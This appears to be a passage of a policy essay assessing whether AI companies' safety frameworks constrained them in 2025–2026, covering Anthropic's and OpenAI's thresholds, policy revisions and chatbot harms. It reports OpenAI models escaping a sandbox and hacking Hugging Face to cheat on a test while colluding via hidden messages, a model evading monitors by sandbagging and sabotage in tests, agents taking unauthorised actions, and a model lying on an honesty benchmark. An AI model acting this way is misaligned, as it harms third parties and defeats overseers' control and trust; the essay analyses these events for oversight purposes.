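When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower of the company's biological thresholds. In that situation, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft.

Anthropic had to make the model robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" its knowledge of CBRN weapons, and the policy set seven criteria for showing this. In a report on the safeguards, Anthropic described large-scale attacks on earlier versions of its classifiers. The company tested the newer versions with automated checks and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It also examined how well it could respond to newly discovered jailbreaks, and then judged the safeguards sufficient.

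The classifiers were a real but modest burden for Anthropic, which expected them to make jailbreaking much less successful while adding only "moderate" computing costs. There is no public sign that the launch was delayed.

Other explanations for these safeguards are fairly weak. California did not enact SB 53 until September 2025, and few customers choose a model because it refuses questions about pathogens. Anthropic had reasons to fear lawsuits and bad publicity over its earlier models, but it had not given them ASL-3 safeguards. A more capable model increases the risk of both, so these fears may have played some part.

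The requirement to guard against theft is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required the company to protect its model weights from a range of possible thieves, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the launch, excluded sophisticated insiders from this requirement, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

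There is a case for the change. The biological threshold concerns people with only basic training, who are unlikely to hold such a job, and any company would struggle to stop a determined insider. But the timing is awkward. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic already met the old requirement. If it did, it had little reason to narrow the requirement that week. If it didn't, changing the requirement let it avoid both delaying the launch and breaking its promise.

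An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's process for changing its rules in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, saying that the board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but when Obsolete checked, the company's website listed only four directors. The classifiers are evidence that the frameworks constrain developers, though the burden was modest, but the security requirement is not, because Anthropic narrowed it just before it applied.

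### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up much more in April 2026, when it decided not to put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software and restricted them to using it for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same ability could help defenders repair software and criminals break into it.

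Outside testing partly supported the concern. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated corporate network attack estimated to take an expert at least ten hours. But the simulated network had no active defences, and the model failed a separate simulation involving industrial equipment.

Anthropic did not sell its best model to ordinary customers for about two months. On June 9 it launched a newer model in two forms. Anthropic said Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked work in high-risk areas such as biology and hacking, while Claude Mythos 5, without those blocks, went to a small number of trusted partners. Starting in early April, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. In an explanation quoted by Gizmodo, the company said that Mythos was capable enough to attract "well-resourced attackers" and that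 this work took priority over research where necessary.

The decision fails the test, though, because the framework did not call for it. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier. Under it, the company assessed the risks from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research, but not from hacking. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model.

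It is fair to criticize Anthropic's framework for having no threshold for the danger that worried the company most. The framework may have helped build the staff and testing habits that let Anthropic notice the danger, but a company that sells a coding model to large businesses would have reasons to test the model's hacking ability anyway.

Anthropic may also have had other motives for withholding the model. Calling a model too powerful to release is good advertising, and a company whose model helped criminals could face lawsuits. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*), and a programme to secure important software could have helped repair that relationship. There is no direct evidence that any of these motives decided the matter, and the test results were themselves a good reason to withhold the model.

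### The withdrawal that the government forced

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched in June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models became available again on July 1.

Anthropic had assessed the models under its own policy and released them, so the government's order stopped something that the policy had allowed. The order lasted 19 days, and no framework had imposed such a restriction on the company. Anthropic could not reinterpret or replace the order as it could its own policy.

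The episode is evidence only about whether a company can escape a framework or a government order, not about whether the order was wise. Government orders have a different weakness from frameworks, since a sudden order gives a developer little chance to prepare safeguards, while a published threshold at least lets it prepare them in advance.

Voluntary decisions made after June are harder to interpret, because every American developer knew by then that the government could remove a model within days of its launch. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that held back a model in this period might have been following its framework or trying to avoid an order. Government pressure is therefore a stronger alternative explanation for the decisions on Astra and in November than for those on Opus 4 and Mythos Preview.

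### Astra

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a threshold for hacking, and in August 2026 it had to apply it to a valuable model that it was preparing to release. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "critical" level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and develop working ways to exploit them, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.
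- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The company then ran more tests, including expert assessments in which Astra broke through the defences of a well-protected browser, and concluded on September 1 that the model met the threshold.

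OpenAI's framework required safeguards, both during development and before release, against people misusing Astra and against the model taking harmful actions without being told to. The company trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, isolated the systems in which it worked, and set up monitors that could stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of jailbreak tests, leaving about one in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

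#### What the delays cost

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release but did not say when it had originally planned to launch. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model on September 3 and that paying users would follow within days. That limited release came 27 days after the first warning, so the warning can't have delayed it by more than about four weeks.

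OpenAI also described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold until August 28. OpenAI acknowledged that its access limits would also prevent customers from doing some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

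#### The threshold or the Hugging Face incident

Much of this slowdown might have happened without the threshold. In August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and to evidence of Astra's hacking ability. In September, it said it had paused frontier training for two weeks in response to the incident.

Anthropic, which had no hacking threshold, also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI built tools that can automatically stop suspicious activity by a model, according to Fortune (2026). If a company without a hacking threshold reacted to its own incidents in much the same way, OpenAI's two-week pause is poor evidence that its threshold made a difference.

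The threshold probably explains other measures better. OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Once it decided that Astra might be critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a reason to monitor both models, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI monitored Astra more. A cautious company might have made the same distinction without a framework, because Astra was better at hacking. But OpenAI had a written rule that called for stronger safeguards, and it acted on the rule at once.

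OpenAI's promised halt to development was only partial, however. The company announced stricter controls with its first warning and let work that met them continue. The work that took longest to secure was halted for longer.

Government pressure could explain the restricted release about as well as the framework does. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and officials had shown in June that they could act against a model they disliked. Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the extra monitoring inside the company, since outsiders would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI had done it.

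#### Deciding that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that the model was critical, but it had already been strengthening the safeguards for weeks. It is less clear whether those safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

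In those tests, people pushed the model to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A reasonable person could agree, but someone more cautious could have waited, given the same rule and results. The Astra case is good evidence that a threshold can make a company add safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it can make one give up a release.

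### Anthropic's pause in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced three separate decisions, which some news reports confused. CyberScoop, for example, reported that Anthropic had delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks, but the delay applied to the training of its next model.

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports this pause. It depends on the classifiers and has no announced end date.
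- The company delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model. Employees could make only limited use of it while Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It may extend this delay if it is not satisfied with its progress.

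These decisions probably hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

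Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for a legal waiting period.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much the training delay set Anthropic back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were a sham. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it would have a year earlier, because OpenAI had paused some of its own training over the summer.

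#### Other reasons to pause

Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the training delay. But Anthropic was under pressure from critics. Shortly before its shares began trading on November 19, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. A pause was a good answer to these critics. But if Anthropic had wanted only publicity, an essay would have taken much less effort than moving more than 100 people off model development.

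Political pressure is a more serious rival explanation. Democrats had won control of Congress, starting in January, and Lotz notes that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Anthropic had also known since June that the government could take its models off the market. By restraining itself, the company could make a harsher intervention less likely and gain influence over the legislation that Amodei was proposing in the same essay.

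Liability explains the release pause well, because a company that released a model after finding its own classifiers inadequate would struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care if someone misused the model. But liability is a poor explanation for the training delay, since nobody can misuse a model that hasn't been trained yet.

The effect of Anthropic's stock market listing is harder to assess. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a single day's trading is weak evidence that investors reward a company for slowing down. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, so investors may have taken the pause as a sign of how powerful the new models were. If investors do reward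 delays, Hermle and Leicht were wrong to expect them to punish a company for slowing down, and a delay costs shareholders less than it appears to. The listing may better explain why Amodei announced the delay than why Anthropic chose it, since it is risky for a public company to hide a setback to its main product from shareholders.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record shows it will sacrifice revenue for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. The November decisions could easily be a mixture of choice and pressure.

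#### Whether the policy required the pause

Anthropic's framework almost certainly did not require the release pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no threshold for hacking, and for biological weapons it requires only that existing protections stay as strong as they are. Amodei applied a higher standard when he complained that the classifiers fell short of what more capable models would need.

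The training delay is harder to judge, because the policy promises delays in some competitive situations once a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In April, Anthropic described that threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. ABC News reports a METR estimate, published a few weeks before Amodei's essay, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That rate is similar to the threshold but may not meet it, because Anthropic counted only progress caused by AI when it applied the threshold to Mythos Preview, and METR attributed much of the speed-up to AI, but not all of it.

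Amodei did not cite the threshold when he announced the training delay. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, which suggests the standard was new. The company deserves credit for setting it, but Anthropic can lower it or resume releases without breaking any promise in its policy.

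## Cases where a commitment was reinterpreted, missed or dropped

In November 2026 Anthropic held back models without having promised to. Critics more often complain that a company released a model that seemed to break a promise, or withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep. These complaints cover three kinds of conduct. In a breach, a company breaks its own rule while the rule is in force. In a disputed reading, critics allege a breach and the company replies that the rule never applied. In an open revision, the company changes the rule publicly and gives its reasons.

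Most of the allegations of breaches come from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher, who writes for the group, also reports how the companies defended themselves.

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025 xAI added an unusually precise rule to its framework. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its apparent beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark.

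xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. Honesty clearly matters in that work too, since a programmer who asks whether the model ran the tests needs a true answer. There may be a case for judging coding models by a different benchmark, but xAI would have had to write that exception before the release. Of all these cases, this one is the closest to a plain breach.

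The breach was easy to see because xAI had set a numerical limit. If it had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptable", nobody could have shown that 71.9% was too much. But the limit was also very lax, and xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored just under it, at 49%. The rule may have pushed xAI to make its models more honest, or the company may have stopped trying once it had passed. The framework itself was also late. The draft xAI published in February 2025 was largely placeholders, and the fuller version missed its deadline by six months.

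### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's framework commits it to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, the company released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before answering. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

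The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short report on a model's abilities and tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since its launch. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one.

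The inference is plausible, but it rests mostly on the timing and the jump in the score. A mode that reasons for longer would score somewhat higher than Gemini 3 Pro even if it used the same underlying model. Google may also have kept its promise by running the further evaluations without publishing them, because the wording Gallagher quotes doesn't mention publication. An evaluator with access to Google's records could quickly settle the factual question by checking which model was running on February 12 and which tests it had undergone.

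### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in the same month and classed it as "high" for cybersecurity, its first model to get that grade. Gallagher argues that the grade should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model doing harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

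OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It admits that it has no robust way to measure that ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

This reading is also disputed, but OpenAI's side looks weak. If a safeguard depends on an ability that the company can't measure, the company can always say that nobody has shown the model has it. Six months later, OpenAI treated doubt the opposite way and tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the gap in its own report. But if it had meant a narrower commitment, it could have amended the framework before the release. No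 outside body could rule on the question before customers had the model.

### The reported end of OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, gave a Preparedness team the everyday work of testing models for catastrophic risk. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and the next day added an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

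The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both describe senior staff handling separate risks, such as biology and hacking. The spokesperson said these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, whom the company had not previously named in that role. Constantin had complained in the original article that no single team now saw all the risks together, and OpenAI in effect replied that Jain does.

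The reorganisation is poor evidence of a breach. A company can reorganise its staff without breaking any threshold, and the work evidently continued, because OpenAI issued its first warning about Astra on August 7, about a week after the reported change. But the public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had changed how it organised its assessment of catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases

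In April 2025, OpenAI added the clause that lets it relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model. OpenAI reasoned that the rival's model would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. For example, if anyone can get help with a pathogen from an unguarded model, blocking the same request in ChatGPT protects fewer people.

That reasoning holds only up to a point. A second unguarded model may still help attackers whom the first one failed to help. A government might also force the rival to withdraw its model, leaving OpenAI's relaxed safeguards as the weak spot. OpenAI adopted the clause openly, before any of its models had reached the high level, so it wasn't adopted to permit a particular launch.

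Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. GovAI traces it to the first version, from 2023, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds soon without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would also have to press the American government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and few people who praised the promise to pause seem to have given it much weight.

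### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic entirely replaced its promise to pause. The table, based largely on GovAI's comparison, shows the main differences from the previous version of its framework.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and release | None for models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risk acceptable | Promises delays only in two competitive situations |
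| Safeguards if rivals lack them | Starts high, and may go lower | Starts lower, and goes higher if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protecting model weights from states | Required at higher capability thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has made the risk acceptable | No separate threshold |
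| Existing protections against biological misuse | Required | Required |

Anthropic promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, meaning one that reaches its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if its protections are worse than those of competitors with such a model and it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. These promises are much narrower than the old one, because neither would require a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

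#### Why Anthropic changed it

The company's main argument was about competition. In a TIME interview that Futurism quotes, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

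Holden Karnofsky helped invent such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he explains that the old policy implied protecting model weights even from state-backed hackers once a model reached certain thresholds. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, and Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Staff therefore knew that concluding a model had reached them could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call as a result.

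This insider account confirms part of the critics' case. However, the pressure arose both because a finding had a very expensive consequence and because the company that would bear the expense also made the finding. Anthropic removed the consequence, but it could have eased the pressure and kept its promise by having outside evaluators make the finding instead. Karnofsky would reply that the promise was bad in any case, because he thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would not have made anyone safer.

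Karnofsky's reason is what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can't show that a risk is low but lacks compelling evidence that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this position would have nothing convincing to show a government, and he expects people would accuse it of crying wolf while its rivals used the news to raise money. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity. In the earlier two-company example, such a rival would release its model whether or not Anthropic paused, so trust cannot help.

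The weak point in this argument is that nobody had tested it. A pause by the leading safety-minded developer might have given governments the evidence of seriousness they lacked, and GovAI thinks it could have been a credible signal that encouraged collective action. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances but has very little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

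#### What Anthropic kept and added

Karnofsky also offers some of the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. He believes Anthropic's models would be much easier to jailbreak for help with biological weapons without the policy. Besides building classifiers to block such requests, the company needed engineers to fit them into its products and keep them cheap to run, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold the models to run the classifiers too. All these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. One commenter under the post, who had thought about the question for only about five hours, guessed that a determined attacker could still jailbreak any model in about ten hours.

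Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The new policy therefore requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of such goals. One is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's bug bounty participants combined. Another is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments and promises to grade its own progress. By April it had met two of them. One of the two was only to launch some security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals.

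The other main addition was the regular Risk Report, which also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. If the company thinks its models are dangerous, it must say so in the report, even if rivals' models are no better. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. In version 3.2, two months later, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews as well. GovAI was at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably, mainly because of the reports and the Roadmap.

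These additions give outsiders more information about what Anthropic is doing, but they don't stop it from doing anything. Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous and that it will release the model anyway.

#### The timing and the old promise

Version 3.0 also removed a nearer threshold, a change that has attracted less attention. The old policy required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the removal, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point but that ruling it out was becoming hard. The practical loss may be small, since Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year,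 so that effort began before the Opus 4.6 assessment.

Anthropic's revision did not breach the text of its policy, because the company had always kept the right to amend the policy and the exception for rivals made the pause conditional. But the commenter who doubted the jailbreak protections also reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company "to a mast", meaning that it could not give in to later temptation. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. People who joined or defended the company on that basis have a fair complaint, even though Anthropic revised the policy openly.

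### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The harshest public response came nine months later, on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, the signatories accused the company of trading on its reputation for safety after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center cited the February revision to support this accusation. It also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage.

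Anthropic announced the February change, published its reasons and let the person who led it write thousands of words about what had gone wrong. It made the security change of May 2025 more quietly, in a footnote eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4.

The signatures are also hard to interpret as a judgment on the promise to pause. The signatories agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with so much power, but some of them probably do not object to the February revision. They include safety researchers and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and is unlikely to want a promise to stop.

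For the argument about reputation, the consequences of the revision matter more. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. Anthropic nevertheless raised over $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors were buying a fast-growing business and may never have cared about the promise, so the offering is weak evidence of how employees or officials reacted. Still, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety framework without visibly hurting its access to money, as Hermle and Leicht's theory would predict.

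### Whether an open revision counts as much as a breach

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. GovAI similarly preferred an honest withdrawal to Anthropic keeping the promise and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception when the time came. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the extra risk from its own models.

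This seems right as a judgement of a company's honesty. Anyone relying on xAI's limit in August 2025 had a limit that did not apply in practice, whereas readers of Anthropic's announcement knew what they could no longer count on, as did legislators. Karnofsky accepts that the message to legislators was that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation, and he thinks this is true.

Openness matters much less to whether frameworks constrain developers. xAI's breach concerned one model, and critics could still cite the limit when the next one came out. Anthropic's revision lifted a requirement from every future model, so critics can no longer accuse the company of breaching it. An open revision of a central promise is therefore stronger evidence than a single breach that frameworks don't constrain developers, however well the company argues for the change. If Karnofsky is right that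 Anthropic should never have paused alone, the old promise would not have held when it was needed, and the revision only made this public earlier.

Mild suspicion of looser rules is reasonable, and it should grow as a model gets closer to the threshold. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that a looser rule is worse, but outsiders seldom have the information to do that. The company does have it, but also benefits from the change. Defenders can still fairly object that a policy nobody may loosen would be a bad one.

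By that standard, the May 2025 change looks worse than version 3.0, although it was far smaller. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders because the biological threat required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. That is a decent argument, but it would have been just as good six months earlier. Karnofsky has since written that staff disagreed about whether the security standard covered employees with authorised access to the weights, and that stopping such people would have been unrealistic in the time available. This makes it more likely that Anthropic could not have met the stricter reading at launch. Version 3.0 looks better because it came before any model had forced a pause, though Anthropic expected that one might.

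A notice period would make it less useful for a company to loosen a rule shortly before a release. If looser rules could take effect only 90 days after publication, the security change would have applied from August 12, 2025, and Anthropic would have had to launch Claude Opus 4 in May under the older wording or wait. Version 3.0 would have applied from May 25, 2026, so Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos Preview in April by the old thresholds, including the one for entry-level research. Anthropic's actual policy allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect. A company could also shorten a notice period it had set for itself, unless someone else enforced it.

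Karnofsky also predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. His prediction has held up so far, since no such policy required Anthropic to pause its releases in November. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic was evidently still willing to stop after dropping the promise, but the decision now depends on its leaders' judgment at the time.

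## Serious harms below the thresholds in 2025 and 2026, and who responded

Defenders of narrow frameworks say that company policies and existing law deal with the harms the frameworks leave out. This section tests that claim against six cases. In three, developers were testing or using AI agents when the agents took unauthorised actions on other organisations' computers. The other three concern deaths and violence that families and officials blame on chatbots, and sexualised images of real people.

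| Case | Who was hurt, and how badly | Did a framework cover it? | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | One company lost some private data and credentials; no reported injuries | It covered hacking, but required no safeguards at this stage | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion; OpenAI tightened its controls; California sued |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | A government health service; the prime minister called the direct effects minor | As above | The government, once it found out in September |
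| Claude acts on real websites, reported October 2026 | Public agencies received false or incomplete forms | No | Anthropic cut internet access in its tests; the White House demanded disclosure |
| Deaths of minors who used Character.AI | Several teenagers died | The company had no safety framework | Families sued; the company then restricted minors |
| Suicides and violence linked to ChatGPT | Users died, and a woman was stalked, according to lawsuits | No | Families and at least eight states sued; OpenAI added protections |
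| Sexualised images made with Grok, winter 2025–26 | Very large numbers of women, and some children | No | Regulators in several countries; X then restricted Grok |

Nearly all these responses came after the harm. The list leaves out harms that company policies prevented, so it doesn't prove that those policies usually fail. ChatGPT may refuse thousands of dangerous requests for each one that leads to a lawsuit. The cases are better evidence of what happens after prevention fails.

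### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. For the tests, it switched off the filters that stop its released models from attacking computers, and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open access to the internet. The models got out, and some of them searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. Hugging Face seemed likely to have them.

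OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Altogether, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. OpenAI later found that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, according to updates to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026).

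This is far less severe than thousands of deaths, but it is serious. For *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose. He said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that it could lead to an indictment or sanctions.

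The models were cheating on a test, and much of the cheating was pointless. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most agents had already found an answer by cheating, but kept going because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Some agents refused to join in and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Others had doubts but went ahead when another agent told them to.

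#### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. During training in May and June, agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May. When agents caused an outage in an internal service in early July, security staff repaired the service and the tests resumed. But the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been in contact, and by July 8 the agents had found a new way to communicate.

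OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test.

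Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI says that its own alarm went off on July 19, that its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and that it went public on July 21. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

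### Why neither the framework nor California's law applied

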